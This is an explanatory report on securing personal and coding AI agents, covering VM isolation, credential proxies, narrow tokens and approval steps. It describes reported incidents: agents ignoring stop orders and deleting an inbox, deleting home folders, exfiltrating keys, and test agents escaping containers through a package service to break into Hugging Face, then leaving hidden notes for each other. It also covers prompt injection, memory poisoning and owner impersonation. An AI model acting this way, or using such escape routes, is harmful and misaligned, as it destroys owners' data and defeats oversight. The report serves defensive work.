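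This division makes sense for someone who keeps their most valuable credentials in a password manager outside the VM. The VM lowers the chance that a hijacker gets into the password manager, and the limits on the keys reduce the loss if somebody hijacks an agent. But the VM's firewall lets the agents connect to the whole internet, so a hijacker could copy the keys out. A spending cap would limit the bill, but it would not stop the hijacker from using a GitHub key to change any code the key can write to.

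## Incidents with agents that held live credentials

In Long's set-up, a hijacker could misuse the agents' keys without leaving the VM. Other people's agents have already caused harm in a similar way. In some of the best-documented incidents, isolation held but did not prevent the harm. In others, it was missing where it would have helped, and in one it failed. The first case here involves a personal agent in ordinary use, and the rest involve coding agents, an office agent, and agents that researchers or AI companies were testing.

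### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had been deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting anyway. Within three minutes she went from asking what it was doing to ordering it in capital letters to stop, and it carried on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

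Yue had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent to stop it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her message telling the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". It is not clear whether she used the Mac mini for anything else, but this makes little difference because the agent deleted emails in a Gmail account with access she had given it. Gmail would have accepted the same requests from a container or a VM.

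Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's context. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she said, the agent lost her instruction to wait. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. Her explanation is plausible, but she had not finished investigating.

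The off switch worked, but only after the agent had deleted many emails. Yue might have stopped the agent sooner by using her phone to revoke its access in her Google account settings. Letting the agent read mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss, and it needed no more access than that to make suggestions. One of its commands referred to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover some of the emails.

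### Files that left Claude Cowork's VM

Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a VM that can contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. Anthropic's engineers wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The egress control checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

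Keeping the user's credentials outside the VM did not help here, because the malicious file contained the attacker's own key. An agent can therefore leak its owner's files without the owner's credentials if it can read the files and contact a service where the attacker has an account.

Anthropic's engineers had thought of the approved list as the places Claude was allowed to contact. They now think of approving an address as allowing everything anyone can do there, and they have changed the network check to reject an attacker's key. They think the hypervisor worked and the network check, which they wrote themselves, failed. A stronger VM would have let the same files out, so whether isolation failed in this case depends on whether it includes control of outbound traffic.

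### Twenty researchers against six OpenClaw agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested six OpenClaw personal agents for two weeks in February 2026. Each agent ran around the clock in its own cloud VM, with storage that survived restarts. The agents had email accounts and used the chat service Discord. They could run any shell command, in some cases as administrator, and could rewrite their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then tried to make the agents misbehave.

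The VMs kept the agents away from the files and logins on the researchers' own computers. None of the paper's eleven case studies involves an escape from a VM. The harm came through the mail, chat and files that the agents were supposed to use.

One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked an agent he did not own for a list of recent emails. The agent gave him 124 entries and then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the email itself, the agent sent all of it, including the number and bank details. The researchers had invented the owner and his details for the test.

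In another case, a researcher changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent noticed in their existing conversation that the account was not the owner's, but in a new private conversation it accepted him as the owner, deleted the contents of its memory files and gave him administrative control.

Some agents did damage while trying to be helpful. A researcher asked one to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the online mailbox, because the agent had destroyed only what was in the VM. In other tests, two agents kept replying to each other for about an hour, and around ten emails with large attachments disabled a mail server.

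Shapira and colleagues also describe five attacks that the agents resisted. For example, the agents would not forge an email's sender or pass on a malicious announcement. One agent refused to alter stored emails directly, although it could reach the storage where the mail software kept them. Only the model's refusal protected those emails, because the owner had put them inside the same boundary as the agent.

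The set-up broke OpenClaw's rule of one trust boundary per gateway, because people with no authority over an agent could message it directly. Following the rule would have prevented the impersonation on Discord and probably most of the disclosures, though strangers could still have emailed the agent. The researchers set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Several had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and they did not record every failed attempt. They also used an early version of OpenClaw, which they had to upgrade partway through because scheduled jobs often failed to run.

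### Matt Shumer's Mac

The July 2026 deletion of most of the files on a Mac is a simpler case, because a sandbox would probably have prevented it. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote on X that GPT-5.6 Sol "just accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files", according to the AI Incident Database. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) adds that his screenshot showed the agent running a deletion command, and that he acknowledged using full-access mode, in which the agent works directly on the computer.

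Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July that OpenAI had investigated a handful of such reports. He said the deletions happened most often when the user had enabled full access and was running Codex with neither a sandbox nor automatic review of its actions. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. Sottiaux did not name Shumer in the statement, but the description fits his case.

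A sandbox that allows writing only inside the project folder, like the one in Claude Code, would have blocked the deletion. A VM with one shared folder would have limited the loss to that folder. OpenAI has since begun steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

Other companies' agents have made similar mistakes. Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted in December 2025, was that a clean-up command had accidentally included the home folder. Tom's Hardware's *Google's agentic AI wipes user's entire hard drive without permission* reports that Google's Antigravity, another coding tool, erased a developer's whole D drive.

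Two other developers complained about GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same time as Shumer. Joey Kudish lost files from his home folder but had backups. Bruno Lemos said the model had cleared a production database. A sandbox around the files on his computer would not have protected the database if the agent could still log in to it. According to Ticong, OpenAI had seen a comparable mistake before release. A user had approved the removal of three named virtual machines, but the agent could not find them and deleted three others without asking. Narrower permissions at the service are the remedy for both the database and virtual machine cases, as with Yue's inbox.

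### Cloud keys sent out in 24 of 25 runs

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher ran an internal exercise to see whether an employee would start Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The researcher sent a friendly email asking a colleague to run the attached prompt, and the colleague did. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

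With so few runs, the true success rate of that prompt could be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%, and the runs are little evidence about other prompts. Even so, the rate is far higher than for instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. On one benchmark of such attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's engineers explain that their safeguards rely on what the user wants, and here the malicious instruction came from the user. They add that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

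The keys were ambient credentials. Anthropic's engineers conclude that only controls in the environment could have stopped the theft, either by keeping the keys out of Claude's reach or by blocking the outside address. Claude Code's sandbox would have let Claude read the file, but its default network block should have stopped Claude from sending the contents unless the employee approved the connection.

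A personal agent's owner could fall for the same trick, perhaps by pasting a prompt from a forum where it was advertised as a way to tidy up their calendar. Even if the agent ran on a clean dedicated machine, an attacker could use the prompt to request the agent's own tokens.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Isolation failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company had not intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

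The agents worked in containers and were not supposed to have open internet access. One agent gained control of the VM around its container, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it from reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent then got around those controls through a shared package service, an internal server that supplied agents with software. The service had its own internet access for downloading packages, and a previously unknown flaw let the agents use that access, making the service a confused deputy.

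The agents then found 14 logins of Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset. They used these logins and further flaws to obtain credentials from Hugging Face's servers, run code on 41 of the servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI could not have restricted the 14 logins in advance, because they belonged to other people.

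OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet. Staff had already traced suspicious activity to the same series of tests in late June, but decided they did not need to stop the tests.

These were test agents that had orders to find and exploit flaws, used enormous amounts of computing and shared their discoveries. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a personal household assistant would break out. But homes also have devices with wider access than the agent, such as a storage drive or a home-automation hub. If the agent can send requests to one of these devices, isolation depends on that device's security as well as the VM's.

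Anthropic also disclosed four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a configuration error had connected supposedly simulated environments to the internet.

### What would have changed the outcome

A stronger boundary and narrower credentials would have helped in different cases.

| Case | With a stronger boundary around the agent | With narrower credentials |
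|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | No change | Read-only access would have prevented the deletions |
| Files leaving Cowork | No change from a stronger VM; a stricter network check would have blocked the upload | No change, because the attacker supplied the key |
| The researchers' OpenClaw agents | No change in the main failures | Fewer private emails to disclose |
| Shumer's Mac | A sandbox would have protected the home folder | No change, because deleting local files needed no online login |
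| Anthropic's exercise | Keys out of reach, or no way to send them | The stolen keys would have been worth less |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A package service without the flaw would have blocked that route to the internet | Weaker Hugging Face logins would have made the break-in harder |

In the earlier loss formula, Shumer's files and the cloud keys in Anthropic's exercise count as loss on the host, and Yue's emails count as loss through granted credentials.

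### How poisoned memory survives a restart

Restarting a hijacked agent reloads its memory files, including anything an attacker has added to them. By default, OpenClaw also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, so the model can receive the attacker's text 48 times a day even when the owner isn't using the agent.

Shapira and colleagues tested a version of this attack. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on a website where the researcher could edit it at any time. He later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members. Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down, sent emails without permission and removed people from the server, including members of the research team.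 It refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions and Ash eventually complied in every case.

An owner who searched Ash's memory for malicious instructions would have found only a link to a document. Version control on the memory folder would have recorded when Ash added the link but not later edits to the document, because it was on another website. The owner would have had to notice the link, open it and work out who could edit the document.

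The link also let the attacker try as many times as he wanted. On the benchmark that Anthropic's engineers cite, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An agent that opened a linked document every half hour would give an attacker 100 attempts in just over two days.

An owner who moves an agent from an old laptop to a new dedicated machine will normally copy its memory, and if that memory has been poisoned, the attacker's text is copied too. Stronger isolation on the new machine does not remove that text. Poisoned memory can also spread from one agent to another, as when Ash sent the constitution link to other agents without being asked.

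Agents that start afresh for each task can also acquire a shared memory. In OpenAI's tests, agents in separate containers left notes for each other in the package service, at first using only a login that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI cleared the notes when it rebuilt the service in early July, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. A mailbox or shared calendar can act as a shared memory at home. If the owner rebuilds the agent's computer but leaves a malicious email in the inbox, the new agent may well read it too.

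Persistence can also help the owner. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote a rule into its memory requiring it to show her a plan and get her approval before acting. OpenClaw reloads its memory files, so the rule is less likely to be lost in compaction than an instruction given once in chat. The model can still fail to follow the rule, and an attacker who can edit the file can remove it.

### Which incidents become public

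These cases are accidents, deliberate tests, a vulnerability report and break-ins that resulted from AI companies' own testing. None is a known criminal attack on somebody's personal agent. They show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are.

An incident is more likely to become public if it is dramatic or happens to somebody well known. Yue's job attracted journalists to her story, and Shumer's post had been viewed 4.5 million times, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. If someone with 40 followers loses the same files, the loss may never be reported outside a support forum. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, points out that complaints from a few users are not statistical evidence against a model, because many other things can make an AI system misbehave. OpenAI's description of the deletions as extremely rare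 is hard to check without knowing how many people used full-access mode.

Successful isolation attracts much less attention. Suppose attackers hijack 100 agents in VMs. In 90 cases they look for the owner's files, find none and give up, and in the other ten they misuse the mail account. If only owners who suffer harm report it, the public record will contain the ten cases in which attackers did harm without escaping the VM, but none of the 90 in which the VM prevented harm. The number of cases in each category above therefore can't be used to estimate how often isolation works.

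Companies also decide what outsiders can examine. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7–13 July in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs of May and June and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's technical report describes both, but it is the company's account of its own mistakes. Anthropic's engineers also chose which of their failures to write about, and companies that publish nothing may have had worse ones.

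Data theft is probably the most under-reported harm, because the owner may never find out about it. If an agent sends a stranger copies of nine emails, the originals are still in the mailbox. By contrast, Yue watched her emails disappear, and Shumer could hardly have missed that his Mac was almost empty.

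## Designs that keep credentials outside the boundary

In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude could send out the colleague's cloud keys because it could read the file that held them. A credential proxy keeps keys outside the agent's container or VM and adds them only to approved requests, so the agent can use an account without holding its password or token. Several products now work this way and protect the keys fairly well, but most do much less to check what the agent does with an account.

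### How a proxy handles one request

Suppose an agent in a VM wants to save a draft reply to a plumber in its owner's Gmail account.

1. The agent sends the request with a placeholder, a meaningless string, where the token would normally go.
2. The request goes to the proxy on the host, because the VM has no other route to the internet. The proxy checks the destination and refuses any that the owner has not approved.
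3. The proxy checks the action, such as whether the request would save a draft or send a message.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to Gmail.
5. Gmail saves the draft and answers. The proxy removes any copy of the token from the answer before passing it to the agent.
6. The proxy logs the destination, the action and the outcome, but not the token.

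Traffic to Gmail is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt the request before it can check the action or add the token. To do this, it presents its own certificate, which the owner has configured the VM to trust. *Tracekit Box* creates a separate certificate authority for each VM and limits it to the sites that need a key. By default, its proxy does not decrypt connections to other sites, so it can see their destinations but not their contents.

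*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for healthcare companies, in which a proxy holds the keys in a second container beside each agent's own. Somebody who hijacks the agent can send requests through the proxy but cannot copy the keys, and the proxy limits the number, size and destination of the agent's requests. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also offers a proxy outside its sandbox that adds keys to requests.

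A limit on requests can greatly reduce the harm a thief does. Suppose a thief with a copied token sends 500 emails a day and the owner notices after ten days, when 5,000 have gone out. If the thief has to go through a proxy that allows 20 a day, the total is 200, and the owner can end the attack by unplugging the agent.

### Reading and drafting without sending or deleting

Many owners would like an agent to read mail and draft replies but never send or delete anything. The simplest solution would be a token that allows exactly this, but neither Google nor Microsoft offers one. The Gmail permission, or scope, for managing drafts also allows sending. Microsoft has a separate permission for sending, according to Nylas, which connects other companies' software to email. But Microsoft's permission for saving drafts also allows deleting messages.

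| Action | Google token for reading and drafting | Microsoft token for reading and writing | Rule in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | Allowed | Allowed | Allow |
| Save a new draft | Allowed | Allowed | Allow |
| Send a message | Allowed | Refused | Refuse |
| Delete a message | Refused | Allowed | Refuse |

The proxy therefore has to stop the agent from sending mail. A list of permitted requests is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the mail service may later add a way to send that the forbidden list doesn't cover. The permitted list should probably allow only the creation of new drafts, since permission to manage drafts also covers drafts the owner has started.

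The agent also has to connect through Gmail's API rather than IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the protocols ordinary mail programs use. Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires any use of those protocols to have the scope for full control of the mailbox. That scope includes permanent deletion, so a stolen token with it can do much more damage than one with a narrower scope.

A test in *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) shows what a draft-only rule can catch. An email told a personal assistant that its owner had to forward a clinic's visit summary to an outside company to get a reimbursement. In two of three runs, the assistant wrote an addressed draft containing private health information. The researchers had turned off delivery, so nothing was sent. With improved instructions, it wrote no such draft in three runs. Six runs are very few, and in real use the rule helps only if the owner reads the draft before sending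 it.

Read access is risky too. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) counts one-time passwords in email among an agent's credentials. Somebody who hijacks an agent that can only read mail may be able to use those passwords to get into other accounts. An owner can have them sent to a phone or to an address the agent can't read.

### Four designs compared

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents in microVMs, uses a proxy much like the one above. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the proxy looks up the key on the host and overwrites the part of the request that identifies the sender. The table compares Docker Sandboxes with Claude Cowork, Tracekit Box and SideKernel. In all four, the model normally runs on a provider's servers, so the second column gives the location of the software that calls the model in a loop.

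| Design | Where the agent's loop runs | Where the keys stay | What the agent shares with the host | Published testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | On the host, with code running in a VM | The host's keychain; each session's VM gets its own token | Folders the user selects; local connectors run on the host | An outsider's report of a data leak, which led to a new check |
| Docker Sandboxes | In a microVM | The host's keychain, or a file on some Linux systems | Usually the project folder, plus skills, SSH logins and a clipboard it can write to | 19 of 23 usability tests passed |
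| Tracekit Box | In a microVM | The host | A copy of the project folder | 13 of 13 scripted security checks passed; nine flaws found by automated testing |
| SideKernel | In a microVM on a Mac | The macOS keychain | The current folder, the clipboard and network ports | 19 of 23 usability tests passed |

Cowork's session token has fewer permissions than the user's login, and Anthropic can revoke it separately. After files leaked to an attacker's account through an approved address, Anthropic added a proxy that rejects any request to Anthropic's API without this token. The proxy blocks requests made with an attacker's key, unlike most credential proxies, which keep the owner's key from leaking. It runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. An agent that gained root in the VM might therefore be able to interfere with the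 proxy. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the VM's kernel and would keep working even if an agent gained root.

Docker's proxy should also defeat the method used against Cowork if the owner has stored a key for the service. The proxy would replace the attacker's key with the owner's, so the files would go to the owner's account.

Docker's protection has some exceptions. If the owner runs a third-party agent and signs in from inside the sandbox, the real token stays there. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the owner's private SSH keys stay on the host, but that any program in the sandbox can ask to use them to log in to other computers or sign code. This access is on by default, so an owner may give it to an agent without realising it.

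The proxy in *SideKernel* handles only Claude's own login. At the first login inside the VM, it copies the credentials to the Mac's keychain and immediately deletes them from the VM. The developer left storage of other secrets for future work, so a mail token would have to be kept in the VM with the agent.

Tracekit Box shares the least with the host. It leaves files that usually hold credentials out of the VM's copy of the project, and the agent's changes reach the original only when somebody applies them. But it is designed for single jobs. By default the VM stops after an hour, and it can't be resumed. A persistent personal agent would need a quite different version.

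None of these proxies is a ready-made solution to the mail example. Docker's proxy decides whether to add a key based on the destination's domain. Tracekit Box similarly controls which sites the agent may contact, but not what it may send them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) comes closer, proposing a broker that gives the agent permission for a narrow action instead of a key and checks that each request has the right form. Jin, Guo and Cheung have built a prototype but have published only a plan for evaluating it. An owner who can program might get the same effect with a small mail program outside the VM that lets the agent only read messages and save drafts.

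### What the evaluations measured

The Tracekit Box checks ran on a real host in a total of 28.5 seconds. They confirmed, for example, that the VM had no network card, that a key reached its intended site, and that the proxy blocked an attempt to put the key in a different part of the request. Each check covers one typical case, and no capable agent has yet tried to escape.

Automated testing with malformed input was more revealing, finding nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. The developer has fixed them all. The most serious could have let a request carry a real key to the wrong website while the log listed only the approved one.

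*SideKernel* measured usability, which matters for security because people don't use a sandbox that gets in their way. Its developer surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents, and only 26 of those 68 used a sandbox. A third of the 68 worked in security, so the share among ordinary users is probably lower. The developer then checked five sandboxes for 23 features, such as pasting images and keeping installed software after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of the features, and the other three each had 12. The developer chose the features and ran the tests, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

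In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential proxy made by their own company, Corvic AI. All 16 probes had the expected result. Code in the sandbox could make a logged-in request to GitHub, but the researchers did not find the key in the sandbox's settings or in 12 places where keys are often stored. The key also did not reach three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. Sixteen probes can show that the proxy works as designed in ordinary cases, but not that it would stop an attacker.

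### Simpler measures, and which survive an escape

A proxy on the host gives little protection once an attacker has escaped to that host, because the keys are there. Limits that the online service enforces still apply.

| Measure | What an attacker who controls the agent's host can still do |
|---|---|
| Proxy on the same host | Probably copy the keys |
| Proxy on another machine | Make any request the proxy allows |
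| Separate account for the agent | Misuse that account, and the owner's too if the owner is signed in on the host |
| Narrow token | Anything the service allows with that token |
| Short-lived token | Use it until it expires, or longer if the host can renew it |
| Spending limit set at the service | Spend up to the limit |
| Revoked token | Nothing with that token |

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes keeping keys in a security chip, where programs can use them but not copy them. The design does not address attackers with administrator rights on the owner's computer, who could probably still use the keys while they controlled the machine. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

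Separate accounts are the easiest of these measures for most households because they need no special software, and they also keep family members' logins apart. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studied agents whose memory could include other people's logins. In 500 runs without memory, no agent acted in someone else's account. This result was almost guaranteed, because the agents had no other source for such a login, but it is a good reason not to let a shared family agent remember passwords.

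Tokens can be limited in how long they last as well as in what they allow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to give an agent permissions for its current task instead of attaching them to its lasting identity. A morning mail summary, for instance, could run with a read-only token that expires after ten minutes. *Right to History* (2026) describes grants that list targets and actions and set a budget, under which an agent can pass on only part of what it has left. An agent with $50 left for groceries could let another agent spend $20, but not $60.

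*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that long-lived permissions increase the damage from a stolen token. Short-lived tokens limit that damage, but a persistent agent cannot ask its owner to sign in every hour, so its software normally keeps a second, longer-lived token to renew the short-lived one. Keeping both inside the boundary leaves little protection from the short expiry, so the proxy should hold the longer-lived token.

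Revoking tokens works best when the owner also rebuilds the machine, because an agent that loses one token may look for others. In an example from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a coding agent whose GitHub token had been revoked searched the machine's credential stores and read a file containing live tokens for two other services. An owner who suspects a hijack should therefore stop the agent, revoke its tokens from another device and rebuild the machine before issuing new ones, because a new token put on the old machine may go straight to the attacker.

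The owner also has to check the account for access that the agent granted to others, because revoking the agent's token may not cancel that access. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), researchers put a two-sentence note on a web page that browser agents visited during a task. In all 73 attack runs without a defence, the agents approved an access request or set up an automatic notification that the task had never mentioned. The runs used two commercial models on the researchers' own test site.

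### Misuse without theft

A credential proxy stops an attacker from copying a key but not from misusing an action that the rules allow. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw was one of the agents that sent an unwanted message, even though its credentials were stored where it could not directly read them.

Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious post in a public GitHub project caused an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every project the user could open. A proxy that checked only the destination would have added the token to each request, because all of them went to GitHub. A token limited to the public project would have prevented the leak.

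Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product. They scored several risks out of 25 with and without the proxy. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4 with the proxy, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The researchers based these scores on judgement rather than measurement, but a company has little reason to understate what its product can do.

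A check at the service can catch some misuse that a proxy misses. When the test site in *The Agent Clicks Approve* compared each request with what the user's task named, none of 70 attacks succeeded, although the agent sent the request every time, and legitimate requests still went through. An ordinary mail service can't make this comparison because it has no information about the task the owner set.

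The proxy is also a new target, because it holds all the keys in one place and has to process requests that an attacker may have written. The Cowork leak and the flaws in Tracekit Box's proxy show that newly written proxies can fail. Larger collections of keys attract attackers too. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that its users had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace their keys.

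A proxy is still worth having for most owners, because without one the keys would be inside the boundary with the agent. But using a well-tested proxy is better than writing one, and the most valuable keys are best kept out of the proxy.

### Approval for actions that cannot be undone

One way to address misuse is to require the owner's approval for irreversible actions. Kenney and colleagues recommend this for transfers, deletions, publication and changes to permissions. In Ganesan's design, each request goes to the owner's phone and describes one action, and approval covers only that action.

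The approval has to cover the exact content, or the agent could show the owner one message and send another. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) describes a program outside the agent that inspects each email at the moment of sending and releases only the exact draft that passed. If the agent changes the text, the program checks it again. A mail proxy could apply the same rule to drafts the owner has approved.

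Approval takes time, and people pay less attention as the requests pile up. An owner who spends 30 seconds approving each of 20 emails spends ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year. If the agent would otherwise save half an hour a day, approval uses up a third of that time.

Approval also stops the agent from finishing some jobs by itself. Tracekit Box waits up to two minutes for a person to approve a connection to an unlisted site, so a request at three in the morning will almost certainly fail. A longer wait solves this for most email, which can be answered in the morning, but not for urgent jobs such as rebooking a cancelled flight before the next one sells out.

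A second AI model could approve actions while the owner sleeps. Anthropic's version for Claude Code blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of commands that go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent attempted ten such commands and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be about an 84% chance of at least one getting through. That risk may be acceptable for changes the owner can reverse, but not for bank transfers.

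Somebody also has to decide which actions need approval. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that methods exist to enforce detailed rules for some agents, but that writing the rules remains an unsolved problem. Payments, deletions, new access grants and email to new recipients are obvious candidates. Web requests are harder to decide on because an agent can leak private text irreversibly through a search query, but having to approve every search would leave the owner little benefit from delegating them.

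For most households, requiring the owner's approval for a short list of actions is probably worth the delay. The agent can still read, sort and draft mail unattended, which is much of what an assistant does with it. For the few jobs that can't wait, the owner can approve a spending limit in advance, such as $300 for rebooking with one airline, paid from a card that holds no more than that amount.
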